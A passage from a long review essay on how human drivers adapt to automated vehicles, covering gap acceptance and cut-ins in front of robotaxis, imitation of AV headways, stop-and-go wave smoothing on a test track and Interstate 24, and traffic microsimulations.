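If the same cars carry a visible mark, the driver can attribute the long gaps to one type of car. The driver then learns how AVs respond when a car cuts in, and can exploit this with AVs alone. A smaller gap is enough in front of a defensive AV, which will probably brake, but waiting is better with a less defensive one because it might not. Reddy thinks whether drivers accept smaller or larger gaps depends on how much they trust the AVs they recognize.

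In the earlier threshold example, drivers could exploit a recognizable fleet from the first car onward. The simulator results suggest that such a fleet also loses its influence as an example, because drivers cannot easily adopt a habit as "how people drive here" if they can see that only the automated cars have it. Robotaxis are very easy to recognize by their sensors and company logos, so their patience seems less likely to spread to other drivers.

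The evidence for this argument is stronger for marked AVs than for unmarked ones. The researchers compared groups by the largest distance between their distributions of critical gaps. This distance was 0.300 for marked AVs, well above the 0.169 needed for significance, but 0.131 for unmarked AVs, where the threshold was 0.130. Reddy reports 16 such comparisons at the 5% level, so roughly one would be expected to reach significance by chance alone. Imitation is a reasonable explanation for the unmarked result, and Reddy finds some support for it in experiments on following distance, but a 0.2-second difference that only just reaches significance is weak evidence.

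Exploitation also looks weaker when compared against traffic without any AVs, where the average critical gap was 6.43 seconds. The critical gap was about 0.3 seconds shorter for marked defensive AVs and about 0.4 seconds longer for marked aggressive ones. The researchers did not test these two differences, but a regression on the accepted gaps gives a similar result. It predicts an accepted gap of 7.9 seconds in front of marked aggressive AVs, and 7.1 to 7.2 seconds in front of marked defensive AVs and in traffic with unmarked AVs of either kind. The clearest difference is that drivers waited for longer gaps in front of marked aggressive AVs. They seem to have been wary of a robot that followed closely, even though it kept more distance than most of the human drivers.

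The middle row of the table bears on whether drivers carry habits formed around AVs over to human drivers. Drivers who had been among marked defensive AVs took smaller gaps in front of those AVs than other drivers took in front of aggressive ones, but they gave human-driven cars as much room as the other groups did. If anything, their critical gap in front of human drivers was a little larger than in traffic without AVs. This is encouraging, but drivers spent only about ten minutes in each scenario, and it might take months of pushing in front of robotaxis for the habit to affect how they treat other drivers.

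### In front of the car and behind it

In the Dutch field test, the label or the note changed how participants judged whether to pull out in front of the Prius and how they merged back in front of it. It made no difference to how closely they followed, how much space they left to the side while passing, how fast they passed, or how near they were when they began to overtake. Soni and colleagues noticed that both changes occurred where the Prius would have had to react, since a driver who merges in front of another car leaves it to that car to keep a safe distance, while a driver who follows has to do the braking.

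A main conclusion of Reddy's dissertation is that people adapt most in an AV's "forward field of view". The explanation resembles the moral hazard in the model by Di and colleagues, in which drivers take less care because the AV takes more, except that here drivers relax mainly where the AV can compensate. Even a very alert AV can do little to stop the car behind from running into it.

Measurement error might explain part of the pattern. The GPS receivers that recorded following distance were accurate only to about 4 meters, roughly a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so a small change in following distance could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers measured headways after overtaking from video, using the lane markings for scale, because GPS was too imprecise. In a later simulator experiment, Reddy also found changes behind AVs, and now describes the tendency as stronger in front of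 the AV, with some adaptation elsewhere.

Pedestrians and cyclists who cross an AV's path are also in its forward field of view. Reddy cites a questionnaire study by Zhao and colleagues (2022) in which pedestrians reported stronger intentions to cross in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars, and saw less risk in doing so. Cyclists in a photo experiment by Hagenzieker and colleagues (2020) were at first less confident of being noticed by an AV than by a human driver. By the second round of encounters, they had become more confident that the AV would stop.

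A warning may matter more for cyclists than it did for the men in the field test. Vlakveld and colleagues (2020) showed cyclists animated encounters with automated cars at intersections where the cyclist had the right of way. According to Soni and colleagues, those who had read negative information about AVs yielded more often, giving up their right of way rather than exploiting the cars. All three studies recorded judgments about pictures, animations or descriptions, so no participant had to step or ride out in front of a vehicle.

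### Cut-ins around Waymo's cars

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that the "AV" in most experiments with drivers is either a simulated car following a script or a real car with a hidden human driver. Participants therefore never find out how an actual AV responds when they push in. For example, the Prius near Rozenburg would have approached at 40 km/h whatever the man in the parking lot did with his hand.

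Recordings from real AVs avoid this problem. Waymo publishes short clips in which its cars' sensors track everything moving around them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 clips for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median distance between the back of the entering car and the front of the vehicle behind it was 7.58 meters for Waymo cars and 9.57 meters for human-driven cars.

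The two-meter difference is small compared with how much the distances vary from one cut-in to the next, so the groups overlap heavily. In a random pair with one cut-in of each kind, the one in front of the Waymo car will be tighter about 57% of the time. Cars were also going faster when they cut in front of the Waymo car, so Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The medians were then 7.51 and 9.25 meters, a difference that a car traveling at 50 km/h covers in about an eighth of a second.

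The tightest cut-ins, however, were less common in front of the Waymo car. Drivers left less than 5 meters in 9.1% of cut-ins in front of it and in 14.4% of those in front of human drivers. If people thought the AV was easy to take advantage of, they would presumably squeeze in more tightly than they do with each other. Instead, they merged more often at 5 to 10 meters, which accounted for 59% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 37% of the others. This could be deliberate exploitation, but Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers may have correctly noticed how smoothly the car brakes and feel comfortable with a little less room.

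Speed differences could also explain the smaller gaps. Drivers entering in front of the Waymo car were typically about 7 km/h faster than it was, compared with about 4 km/h for those entering in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues take the larger difference as a sign that drivers expect the AV to accommodate them. But in 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the entering car was moving at least as fast as the AV, so the space between them was not shrinking at that moment. A driver who is pulling away from the car behind needs less room to merge safely, so the larger speed difference could produce smaller gaps even if drivers had no opinion about AVs. Matching cut-ins by the speed of the vehicle behind does not remove this difference.

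The AV's tendency to keep a long gap to the car ahead further complicates the comparison, because the spaces it leaves differ from those between human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their data to separate the effect of these gaps from drivers' intentions. The result fits the exploitation hypothesis and agrees in direction with the Dutch field test, but showing that people treat the AV differently because it is an AV would require comparing cases with equal spaces and equal speed differences.

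### Who goes first at an all-way stop

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2,600 encounters at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. The data came from Waymo's recordings in six American cities and from recordings that the ride-hailing company Lyft made with 20 automated Fords in Palo Alto, California. Both companies' cars had roof-mounted sensors that made them easy to recognize.

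Lyft's cars were much more cautious than Waymo's. When an AV crossed a human driver's path after the human had gone first, Waymo's cars reached the crossing point an average of 5.3 seconds after the human had left it, and Lyft's reached it after 7.4 seconds. When human drivers crossed after other humans, the average gap was 4.1 seconds in the Waymo recordings and 4.7 in Lyft's.

To find out who had given way to whom, Rahmani and colleagues calculated a measure called time advantage. At each moment of the approach, they divided each car's distance from the crossing point by its speed to get the time it would need to arrive. They then subtracted the time of the car that eventually went first from that of the car that went second. Suppose a human driver is 20 meters away at 5 meters per second and an AV is 12 meters away at 4 meters per second. The human would arrive in four seconds and the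 AV in three. If the human nevertheless goes first, the time advantage at that moment is −1 second, because the driver who went first had been on course to arrive second.

Negative values of time advantage were more common when human drivers went ahead of Lyft's cars than when they went ahead of Waymo's. The pattern of time advantage did not differ significantly between cases where the human went first and cases where the AV did for Waymo, but it differed clearly for Lyft. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more often, probably because those cars drove more conservatively. Based on the Delft simulator experiment, we would expect people to go ahead of the more cautious AV more often when they can recognize AVs.

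A car that reaches the junction first and then hesitates can also have a negative time advantage, so a negative value does not prove that anybody pushed in. The human who goes first may only be tired of waiting. This probably happened often with Lyft's cars, which pulled away slowly from a stop. Rahmani and colleagues also calculated how hard the second car would have had to brake to avoid a collision. When a human driver went first in crossing encounters, the figure was about 0.65 meters per second squared for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. But it was almost as high, 0.61, when human drivers went ahead of one another in the same Lyft recordings, and all of these figures describe gentle braking. Lyft's cars seem to have often ended up going second, though there is not much evidence that people cut them off dangerously.

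Human drivers also behaved differently when they crossed after an AV, which does not fit the idea that people adapt mainly in front of one. They followed a Lyft car through after 3.9 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for another human driver. They were also on course to need harder braking, and they would have had to do that braking themselves. Rahmani and colleagues think the drivers could not tell whether the AV was yielding or about to go, so they slowed down late. An AV's caution can therefore cause trouble even when nobody is exploiting it.

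The companies' recordings also come from different places, which weakens the comparison between them. Drivers in Palo Alto may treat every hesitant car the same way, including one driven by a nervous human. The recordings don't show who the pushy drivers are, either. Rahmani and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and Zhang in which aggressive drivers were more likely than others to exploit AVs, which agrees with what Tennant's survey led people to expect. But the clips last at most 20 seconds, so nobody can check how a driver who goes ahead of a Lyft car behaves at the next junction, where the other car may have a human driver.

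## How people drive behind and alongside automated vehicles

A driver behind a slow robotaxi may be copying it or may be physically blocked by it. Blocking slows even drivers who resent it, whereas copying is psychological and happens only if the driver takes the robotaxi as a guide to how people drive there.

Measured speed alone doesn't show whether drivers slow down because an AV is holding them up or because they are copying it, but researchers can separate the two in two ways. They can look at drivers in the next lane, whom the AV doesn't hold up, so anyone who drives differently beside it must be responding to what they see. They can also look at what drivers do after the AV turns off the road, because the effect of being held up ends immediately, while a copied habit could last.

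### Beside machines that follow closely

In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) had people in a driving simulator follow a lead vehicle while platoons of automated trucks drove in the next lane. A platoon is a line of vehicles that brake and accelerate together under electronic control, which lets them drive much closer to each other than people safely could. Participants kept significantly shorter headways when the trucks were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart.

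At 90 km/h, a 0.3-second gap is 7.5 meters. A person who takes a second to react travels 25 meters before braking, so this gap is a bad example for human drivers to follow, even partly. Nothing in the participants' own lane had changed, so this result is the clearest evidence that people copy automated vehicles.

The effect may be much smaller on other road layouts. Razmi Rad and colleagues (2021) compared drivers next to a lane reserved for AVs with drivers one lane farther away. Those next to the AV lane followed the vehicle ahead 0.058 seconds more closely, or about a meter and a half at 100 km/h.

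SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, had people drive the same simulated route three times, with AVs making up none, half or all of the other traffic, in random order (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022, *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles*). The AVs were unmarked, but they held their speed more strictly than the simulated human drivers, reacted in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.8, and stayed 0.5 seconds behind the car ahead instead of 1.1. They were careful about speed but not about following distance, much like Google's early cars on freeways.

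The table compares the participants' headways, in seconds, with those of the cars around them. The participants' figures are medians that Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) quote from the published version of the study. The 0.8 is the midpoint between the headways of the two kinds of car.

| Share of AVs | Headway of surrounding cars | Participants' headway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 2.09 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.70 |
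| 100% | 0.5 | 1.35 |

In each condition, participants kept a time gap to the car ahead that was 0.85 to 1 second longer than the simulated cars' gaps, as if they wanted to be more careful than everyone else by a fixed amount. When the simulated cars followed more closely, participants did too.

Their driving also improved in some ways. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles* (2023), the published version, reports that their speed varied less and came closer to the limit as the share of AVs rose. Most of them sped up, since on average they drove below the limit in every condition.

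Pacing probably explains some of this. When every car is an AV, the car directly ahead is one too, and its steady speed makes it easier for the driver behind to hold a steady speed. De Zwart and colleagues give this explanation. A short gap also feels safer behind a car that never brakes without reason, so the shorter headways might be a reasonable response to the car ahead rather than imitation of the traffic in general.

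The study also included a stop at a traffic light with two cars waiting in the next lane, where pacing can't affect how people drive. Participants pressed the accelerator sooner and reached full acceleration faster when those cars were AVs. They may have been copying the AVs, or they may have taken a car starting to move at the edge of their vision as a sign that the light was green.

The sample was also small, and 15 of the 32 people recruited felt too sick to finish. Even so, the platoon and SWOV results agree that people pick up a machine's short gaps along with its steady speed. This is the most important point for the hope that AVs will teach good driving, because human drivers can't acquire the reaction time that makes those gaps safe for an AV.

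### When the machines are the careful ones

Both experiments used AVs that followed closely, so they can't show that people would copy long gaps. The Delft simulator study offers some evidence that they would, since drivers there seemed to imitate defensive AVs that they could not recognize. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) tested this more directly in a simulator in Sweden. Its 18 participants drove on a three-lane highway surrounded either by black, manually driven cars or by red AVs that kept longer gaps and changed lanes less.

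On the main highway, participants' average gap rose from 3.0 seconds among manual cars to 3.5 among AVs, as we would expect if they were imitating the AVs. When they joined from an on-ramp, their average gap fell from 2.3 seconds among manual cars to 1.3 among AVs, although the AVs there also kept longer gaps than the manual cars. Aramrattana and colleagues suggest that the AVs had bunched up in the right-hand lane at a slow, even speed, which may have forced people to squeeze in between them.

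The averages also hide differences between participants, since some widened their gaps among AVs and others narrowed them in both settings. Aramrattana and colleagues compared each person's drives separately and found significant differences in more than 90% of cases. But two drives by the same person in identical traffic might also have differed significantly, because each drive lasted only one to three minutes and readings taken moments apart are not independent. No participant drove in the same traffic twice, so the data cannot be used to test this.

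Personality may explain some of the disagreement. De Zwart and colleagues cite Arthur (2011), who sorted drivers in ordinary traffic into four groups by speed. The two middle groups showed signs of matching the cars around them.

*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a simulator study from Penn State, also found that people's responses varied with their driving style. Its 36 drivers made left turns and lane changes in traffic where 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the cars were defensive AVs. As that share rose, aggressive drivers became more willing to turn left without yielding, the opposite of what we would expect if they copied the AVs' caution. Aggressive and moderate drivers also made bolder lane changes, judged by the distance they kept from other cars. Defensive drivers did not change significantly in either situation.

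This looks like exploitation and fits the 2016 survey, in which combative drivers were the most open to AVs. With 36 people divided among three styles, the lack of a significant change among defensive drivers doesn't mean much. But no group became measurably more cautious, and the drivers who most needed a good example changed the most in the opposite direction.

### Following an AV on a real road

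Rahmati and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, ran car-following tests with an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University. The lead car moved like either an automated vehicle (AV) or a human-driven car, and drivers could not tell which from its appearance. Alhuraish and colleagues report that people followed the lead car more closely when it drove like an AV.

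Accounts disagree about how steadily people drove behind the Bolt. Alhuraish and colleagues write that drivers' speed varied more behind the AV. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021), who reanalyzed the same test, found that speed was about 19% less volatile behind it and acceleration about 24% less volatile. Their finding is what pacing would produce, because a follower's speed mostly matches the leader's speed a moment earlier.

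In another field test, Zhao and colleagues (2020) changed the appearance of the lead car. Drivers who believed in the technology followed more closely when they could recognize the car as an AV, while skeptics stayed farther back. Both groups followed it like any other car when they could not recognize it. If a sample contains equal numbers of believers and skeptics, the average following distance may not change even though every driver has reacted.

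Something like this may have happened in the Dutch field test near Rozenburg, where the average following distance appeared not to change. Aramrattana and colleagues note that half of the participants kept a shorter headway behind the supposed AV and half kept a longer one. Chance would also produce an even split, so this doesn't prove that trust was at work, but it makes the unchanged average poor evidence that nobody reacted.

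Zhao's result with the unrecognizable car seems to conflict with the SWOV study, where people changed their driving among unmarked AVs. The number of AVs may explain the difference. Drivers may change what they expect of traffic when half the cars drive a little differently, but not when only one does. De Zwart and colleagues cite work by Connolly and Åberg (1993) that also suggests contagion depends on how many road users behave in a certain way.

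The average effect on public roads seems to be small. Wen and colleagues (2022) found in Waymo's recordings that people stayed 2.23 seconds behind its cars and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers, a difference of 3 meters at 72 km/h. People's speed varied more behind Waymo's cars than behind human drivers in slow traffic, and less in fast traffic.

### Fitting the gap

Traffic engineers often describe the gap a driver wants as s₀ + vT, where s₀ is the distance the driver leaves when both cars are stopped, v is speed, and T is the headway the driver considers safe. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, starts from this gap and adds a term for how fast the driver is closing on the car ahead.

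In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy and colleagues estimated these quantities for 47 drivers in the Delft simulator. Each drove four times behind a lead car on a single-lane road, for an average of nearly six minutes. The lead car looked either ordinary or automated. Earlier on the route, drivers had met cars that looked the same as the lead car and drove either like people or like AVs, at the speed limit and with constant gaps. For each drive, the researchers found the values of s₀, T and three other parameters that best reproduced the gaps the driver had kept.

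In a study by Reddy and colleagues, drivers stopped about 1.5 meters closer to a lead car that looked automated, and those who trusted AVs tended to stop even closer. The abstract also reports a shorter T, but the AV's appearance had no significant effect on T in the regressions.

The 1.5-meter reduction also calls for some caution. Practice in the simulator had a larger effect, as drivers stopped 2 to 3 meters closer in their second and fourth drives than in their first. The regression also includes a term for cars that both looked and had driven like AVs, which cancels nearly all of the reduction. That term was not statistically significant, but at face value it would mean that people stopped closer mainly behind cars that looked automated but had driven like humans.

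A change in s₀ matters little at speed, where the vT part of the gap is much larger, but it matters more in queues. Reddy and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2019), who studied real crashes between AVs and human-driven cars and found that the most common type was a person driving into the back of a stationary AV.

### Room for one more

The same formula describes the gap an AV leaves in front of itself. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with s₀ = 2 meters, a headway of 1 second gives a gap of 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 meters, and a headway of 2 seconds gives 42 meters. A 5-meter car in the middle of the 22-meter gap has only about 8 meters in front of it and 8 meters behind. In the 42-meter gap, it can follow the car ahead at a comfortable 22 meters and still leave 15 meters in front of the AV.

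When a car enters the gap ahead of the AV, the AV has to fall back from 15 meters to 42, losing 27 meters, or about 1.4 seconds of travel time. A human driver who keeps a one-second headway also loses 27 meters each time a car enters, because the newcomer takes up its own length plus its own gap. But more drivers will want to enter the cautious car's gap. Twenty of them would delay it by less than half a minute, which passengers might not notice, but each one also makes the AV and everybody behind it slow down.

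In Waymo's recordings, its cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a driver cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs keep at least 2 meters of extra room beside other lanes, because drivers cut in closer to AVs. The extra room would protect the AV but also make its gap slightly more inviting to other drivers.

The recordings do not show whether Waymo's cars are cut in on more often than other vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues found 4.5 times as many cut-ins in front of human-driven cars as in front of Waymo's. A simple explanation is that each recording contains one Waymo car and usually many human-driven ones. The researchers instead suggest that the AV's longer gap gave drivers fewer opportunities to cut in, but it is unclear why a longer gap would do that.

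The gaps that AVs leave in front of them make them less able to set the pace for the traffic behind. On a single-lane road, everyone behind a slow AV must accept its speed, but on a highway an impatient driver can pass it and move into the gap, so the drivers who stay behind it are the ones who mind its speed least.

### How a steady car calms a jam

A car that leaves room can still help everyone behind it. Dense traffic often jams even without a crash, a merge or a hill. One driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows from car to car until someone stops. This stop-and-go wave then travels backward along the road.

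Suppose the car ahead repeatedly drives at 10 meters per second for ten seconds and then at 5 meters per second for ten seconds. A driver following it could copy every change, or could hold a constant 7.5 meters per second and cover the same distance without braking. At the constant speed, the gap ahead grows by 25 meters and then shrinks by 25 meters, and the drivers behind don't have to speed up and brake either. The steady driver needs those 25 meters on top of the usual safe gap.

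In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could reduce stop-and-go waves by driving steadily. They used 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 meters around. People drove all the cars at first, and waves appeared within about three minutes each time. One car then switched to steady driving. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment and compared the period after the wave appeared with the best period of steady driving.

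| Who kept the steady car's speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking, per vehicle per km | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, at a speed an observer chose | −81% | −43% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +10% |
| Computer, using its own average speed | −55% | −28% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −3% |

Choosing the best period makes these figures look better. In the first version, the result also depended heavily on the car's exact speed. At 6.5 meters per second, the steady car reduced the wave, but slightly fewer cars got around the track per hour than before. It worked best at 7.5. At 8, it was faster than the traffic ahead and kept catching up, and the wave returned. The car therefore has to match the average speed of the traffic around it rather than just drive slowly.

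A trained person could do much of what the computer did, so in principle drivers could adopt this as a norm and have fewer jams without any AVs. But a driver who leaves a gap mostly benefits the drivers behind, and has to put up with others filling it.

The experiment also isolates pacing almost perfectly, because the drivers following the steady car were told not to imitate it. Stern and colleagues instructed them to put an emphasis on catching up whenever a gap opened in front of them, so that they wouldn't smooth the waves themselves.

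### One lane of Interstate 24

In November 2022, a consortium that included the University of California, Berkeley, and Vanderbilt University put 100 partly automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The drivers around them had several lanes to choose from and no instructions from researchers. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's overview article, calls the test the largest experiment of its kind to date. The automated cars ran several different control programs, and 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road.

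In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analyzed one of these cars, a Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes. When it met a wave, the variance of speeds was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 meters behind it than among the cars ahead of it. In the leftmost lane, which had no AV on that stretch, the wave did not weaken.

Stern and colleagues used standard deviation on the track, and variance is its square, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A 52% drop in variance is a drop of about 31% in standard deviation, compared with 81% in the best run on the track. The 52% figure also comes from a single wave on one morning. Still, one car in dense traffic visibly affected dozens of drivers who did not know it was there.

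The effect faded with distance, and strong oscillations started to reappear about 600 meters behind the car. Compared with the 1,400 meters ahead of the car, the variance was 22% lower over the 1,000 meters behind it but 5% higher over the 1,400 meters behind it. The drivers at the back still turned small disturbances into new waves and had not learned to drive steadily from the smoother traffic ahead of them.

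Cut-ins were a problem here too, because a car that entered too close could make the controller switch itself off. The driver then had to rebuild the gap before turning the controller back on. Assertive drivers nearby could therefore stop the automated car from driving steadily, at least for a while.

Other cars in the test used controllers trained by trial and error in simulation, which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, puts the energy savings around the controlled cars at 15 to 20%. The newest study using road data, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses nine weeks of camera recordings from 2024 to study how far emissions could fall if the waves were smoothed, but it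 does not measure what AVs have achieved.

### After the steady car has gone

If pacing changed a norm, people would keep driving steadily for at least a while after the pacing stopped. The track experiment comes closest to a test. In one version, a trained human driver kept a steady speed for about three minutes and then went back to driving like everyone else. Over the remaining 109 seconds, hard braking rose to 9.43 events per vehicle per kilometer, almost exactly the 9.50 recorded before the pacing began. Fuel use and the spread of speeds also nearly returned to their earlier levels. In the first version, the wave came back after the researchers switched off the computer, though it had not regained full strength by the end of the run.

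The drivers had only three minutes to form a habit and were still under instructions to close gaps. The improvement in that setting came entirely from pacing, but commuters might still learn something from months of driving behind steady cars. On Interstate 24, cameras were still recording many stop-and-go waves on weekday mornings in 2024, a year and a half after the test. A brief test with 100 cars was unlikely to retrain Nashville's drivers, so these recordings provide little evidence about the effect of a permanent fleet.

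Pacing alone is not a norm in Bicchieri's sense. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi has formed a belief about one car, and need not think that anyone else drives that way or ought to. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people stuck behind a slow vehicle might want to go faster than they normally would, but one version of their model estimated that drivers' preferred speed was about 6 km/h lower behind a car that looked automated. In the other version, the difference was under 2 km/h and not significant. The lead car spent most of its time at 30 to 70 km/h and nobody could pass it, so the data provide little evidence of how fast anyone wanted to go.

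Pacing could still lead to copying indirectly. People can dismiss a recognizable robotaxi as a special case, but the five cars stuck behind it are ordinary, human-driven cars. A driver in the next lane, or one who joins the road farther back, sees what look like five people choosing to keep to the limit. That kind of evidence changes what people expect of each other.

None of these experiments tested that possibility. The SWOV study could offer a first clue about whether such changes last, because it put the three drives in random order, so some participants drove among simulated humans before encountering any AVs and others did so afterward. If the second group followed more closely than the first, the habit would have lasted at least a few minutes after the AVs were gone. The working paper does not report this comparison, and so few people completed all three drives that it could detect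 only a large difference.

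## Simulations of traffic with a share of cautious vehicles

Experiments with a few dozen drivers show how people react to an AV, but not how long the queue at a junction will be when half the cars are automated. Traffic engineers estimate this with microsimulation, in which a program moves each vehicle along a virtual road in small time steps. A car-following rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, sets each simulated driver's speed and gap to the car ahead, and other rules determine when the driver pulls out of a side road or changes lanes. The analyst chooses how many vehicles are AVs and how they drive, runs the simulation several times with different random arrivals, and records delays, speeds or near-collisions.

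The results depend heavily on how the automated vehicles (AVs) are modeled. *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato et al., 2025) cites work by Shang and Stern in which theoretical AVs raised a road's capacity by up to 7%, while AVs modeled on those already for sale cut it by as much as 35%.

These simulations are usually weakest in how they model human drivers. In *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) note that most such studies use rules developed for all-human traffic, so the simulated people drive the same way no matter how many autonomous vehicles (AVs) surround them. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) warn that driver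 models learned without AVs may be inaccurate once people share the road with them.

### A T-junction with measured adaptation

Reddy and colleagues based their model on the gaps that 95 people had accepted or refused in the Delft simulator. In the model, the probability that a driver takes a gap of g seconds is e^U/(1 + e^U), where U rises with g. For an anxious driver on the first drive of the session, U is −6.88 + 0.85g if the approaching car is a marked, less defensive AV, and −4.12 + 0.45g if it is a human-driven car in the same traffic. This driver would take a five-second gap about 7% of the time in front of the AV and 13% of the time in front of the human-driven car.

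The researchers then simulated a junction where 200 human-driven cars an hour tried to pull out onto a road carrying 600 vehicles an hour. All vehicles kept the same following distances as in the experiment, which for AVs were 1.5 seconds (less defensive) or 3.5 seconds (more defensive). They ran each condition ten times, for an hour each time. The table gives the median delay of a side-road car in seconds, calculated from the differences that Reddy and colleagues report. Without AVs, the median delay was 39 seconds.

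| AVs on the main road | 25% AVs | 50% AVs | 75% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less defensive, no adaptation | 57 | 69 | 95 |
| Less defensive and unmarked, with adaptation | 53 | 62 | 92 |
| Less defensive and marked, with adaptation | 93 | 102 | 167 |
| More defensive, no adaptation | 61 | 94 | 191 |
| More defensive, with adaptation | 58 | 103 | 209 |

When 75% of the main-road cars were marked, less defensive AVs, drivers' adaptation increased the delay by about 75%, from the 95 seconds a conventional simulation would have predicted to 167 seconds. The extra delay came from wary drivers holding back in front of the AVs rather than exploiting them. When the same AVs were unmarked, adaptation slightly shortened the delay.

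The size of this effect is uncertain. The two coefficients that separate marked AVs from human-driven cars are not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.063 and 0.054). They imply that drivers are more willing to enter in front of a marked AV than in front of a human-driven car once the gap exceeds 6.9 seconds, although the average gap at 600 cars an hour is only six seconds. Nobody in the driving simulator had to wait long, and a driver who has sat at a stop sign for nearly three minutes will probably accept a smaller gap, so the longest delays in the table may be too high. The experiment tested only a 50% share of AVs, but the simulation applied the same behavior at 25% and 75%.

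For more defensive AVs, adaptation changed the delay by only −5% to +10%. The rule that best fitted drivers in that traffic used only gap size and did not depend on the type of car approaching. The simulation therefore left out any tendency to exploit marked defensive AVs, although the earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that critical gaps were shortest in front of them.

These AVs still caused the longest delays because they spread out along the main road. At 600 cars an hour, five cars pass every 30 seconds. If they travel in a bunch, one second apart, they leave a 26-second gap before the next bunch. If they keep 3.5 seconds apart, that gap shrinks to 16 seconds, and the other 10 seconds go into short gaps that few drivers will enter. A following distance that is considerate to the car ahead can therefore hold up drivers waiting to join the road, even if nobody changes their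 behavior.

Marking the less defensive AVs also shifted some delay onto other people. Side-road drivers avoided pulling out in front of them and chose gaps in front of human-driven cars instead. At a 75% share, this adaptation raised the median delay of human drivers on the main road by 61% and lowered that of the AVs by 12%. Both changes amount to less than a second per car, but they show that other people's reactions to AVs can delay drivers who haven't changed their own behavior.

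### When unchanged drivers seem to adapt

Saljoqi and colleagues recorded 160 people driving in a simulator and used the recordings to set the car-following rules for simulated human drivers on a 12 km, two-lane highway. These rules stayed the same as the share of AVs rose from zero to 75%. Cautious AVs kept a headway of 3 seconds and aggressive ones 1 second.

As the share of AVs rose, human-driven cars followed more closely and braked less sharply, whatever the AVs' style. Style barely affected following distance, but sharp braking fell further around cautious AVs. The largest difference was in lane changes, which became more frequent around cautious AVs and less frequent around aggressive ones. At a 75% share, lane-change frequency differed between the two conditions by about 2.3 standard deviations.

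Saljoqi and colleagues call these changes behavioral adaptation, and suggest that the larger speed differences they found around cautious AVs may point to exploitation. But their model does not include adaptation in the usual sense. The researchers acknowledge that they left out intentional changes based on trust or emotion, and the simulated drivers could not learn that an AV would brake for them. The drivers changed lanes more often because the same rules gave them more openings.

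Saljoqi's study is still useful as a comparison for real traffic. Drivers in Waymo's recordings also followed AVs slightly more closely than they followed human drivers, and cut in closer to AVs. Saljoqi's results show that some such differences can appear when drivers are only reacting to the space around them.

### Cars that keep to the speed limit

Simulations of speed compliance predate robotaxis. Many concern intelligent speed adaptation (ISA), also called intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers when they exceed the limit or prevents them from doing so. A car kept to the limit by ISA affects the traffic behind it much as a law-abiding AV would.

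In *An exploratory study to determine if a critical mass exists*, Searson, Woolley and Crotty looked for a share of ISA cars at which everyone else would slow down too. They finished the work in 2011, and the University of Adelaide published it in 2024. Their basic case was a 12 km single-lane road with a 60 km/h limit and 500 vehicles an hour. They raised the share of ISA cars from zero to 100% in 5% steps.

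Without ISA cars, the average speed was about 64 km/h. As their share grew, the average at first fell faster than the straight line expected if ISA cars slowed only themselves, because other cars got stuck behind them. By a share of 30 to 40%, the speeds of all vehicles were close to those of the ISA cars. The average then fell more slowly until the share reached 100%, and Searson and colleagues found no critical mass.

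The first cars that keep to the limit have the largest effect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a driver on a road with no passing is held up if any of the five cars ahead keeps to the limit. If 10% of cars do so, the chance that all five are speeding is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance falls to 17% when 30% of cars keep to the limit and to 8% when 40% do. By then few drivers are free to speed, so adding more compliant cars changes little. The effect builds gradually, unlike the sudden tipping that some models predict for conventions.

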